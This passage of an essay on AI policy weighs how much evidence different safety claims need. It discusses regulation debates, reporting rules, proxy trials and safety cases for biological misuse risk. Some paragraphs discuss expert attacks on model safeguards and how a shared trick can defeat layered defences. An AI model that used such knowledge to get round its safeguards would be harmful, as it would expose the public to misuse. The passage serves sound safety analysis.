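Researchers have debated a similar question about regulation. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. They reasoned that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

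Casper and colleagues reply that high standards of evidence for regulation can leave serious risks unaddressed, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, and subtle or unprecedented harms are hard to study. Tobacco companies exploited such standards by demanding more proof for years. Casper and colleagues also criticize the 2024 statement for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to technology companies. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the statement's argument.

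Casper and colleagues separate rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on AI, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Without them, companies may prefer not to know about harms, since a company that never counts distressed users has nothing to disclose. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that a court might later see emails in which engineers describe a product's dangers.

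The decision rule supports requiring less evidence for a reporting requirement than for a ban. Suppose a reporting requirement would produce a net loss of 1 if a suspected harm did not exist and a net gain of 99 if it did. The requirement is worthwhile if the probability that the harm exists is above 1%. A ban with a net loss of 100 if the harm did not exist and a net gain of 100 if it did is worthwhile only above 50%. If the probability is 10%, a government should require the reports and reject the ban.

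Casper and colleagues accept that such rules can burden developers, but argue that the burden is generally far lighter than that of limits on AI. A duty to count distress could be one of the heavier burdens, because it may require software to read people's most private conversations, and a small company can't afford the same studies as OpenAI. The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. By 2025, Bommasani and a larger group were also urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and monitor harms afterwards. They suggested agreeing in advance on how policy should respond to particular evidence, which lets people cooperate even if they disagree about whether that evidence will appear.

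A person can therefore, without contradiction, demand strong evidence before a company calls a system safe, moderate evidence before the company releases it, and little evidence before a government makes the company measure the harm.

### Harms that nobody can test on people

It would be unethical to run a trial in which an AI system helps people carry out a biological attack, so researchers can only randomize harmless tasks that resemble part of the danger. Schwartz and Waters plan to study high-stakes risks with such proxy tasks, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices used them to test virus-building skills. But a proxy trial covers only one step toward harm, so the company also needs a structured argument, which engineers call a safety case, to connect that step to the others.

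One way to build it is to multiply the steps:

extra attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × rise in the chance of success

In an invented example, 200 people a year try to misuse a model in this way, 1% get past its safeguards, and the model's help raises their chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. That gives 0.004 extra attacks a year, or one every 250 years. If the evidence also allows for 3% getting past the safeguards and a rise of 1 percentage point, the result is 0.06 extra attacks a year, or one every 17 years. The company should publish both figures and explain where each number came from.

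The evidence for each step has its own weakness. Usage logs can reveal only the attempts that the company recognizes. Expert testers can attack the safeguards, and if 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that succeed. That bound holds only for attackers like the testers, and once one attacker finds a way through, others can copy it. A proxy trial can estimate how much the chance of success rises, but mostly for the kind of people who volunteer.

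OpenAI relies on layers of protection that would all have to fail for an accident to happen. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1 in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated. But if 2% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three, the layers together miss at least 2%, or 20 times as many. A company that uses similar AI models for several layers should test them together.

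For the worst catastrophes, testing alone may never be enough. If the loss would be a million times the benefit, the highest acceptable risk is about one in a million, and showing a risk that low through testing would take about 3 million independent trials without a failure. The company then has to rely on reasons why the system can't cause the harm, or limit who can use it and what it can do. It should say the risk is low under certain assumptions, and list them, rather than call the system safe.

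### The least evidence for each claim

The table shows the minimum evidence that each position's premises seem to require for each of four possible claims. A position's supporters might set some of these minimums differently.

| Claim | Trial before wide release | Release in stages | Evidence matched to stakes | No special rank for trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No harm detected" | A randomized trial, reported with the largest increase it leaves open | Monitoring of live users that names the harms and estimates the share of cases it misses | Any sound study, reported with the largest increase it leaves open | Any sound study, with reasons to think it would have found the harm |
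| "No worse than the previous version for severe distress" | A non-inferiority test passed before most users get the update | The same test, passed during a randomized rollout | The same test for a major update; for a trivial one, a good argument that it can't affect distress | A randomized comparison if the company tests its own product, with reasons why the result will last |
| "Safe for teenagers" | A trial with teenagers, with a comparator and a margin for each serious harm | A limited release to teenagers with a long holdback and the same margins | A trial and a long holdback, because the harm could be severe and permanent | Several kinds of evidence about teenagers, including how the system affects them |
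| "Adds little to the risk of a biological attack" | A proxy trial and expert attacks on the safeguards | The same tests, then release to trusted users first | A safety case with an upper limit for every step, and a stricter threshold if the company publishes the weights | A safety case whose steps each have independent support |
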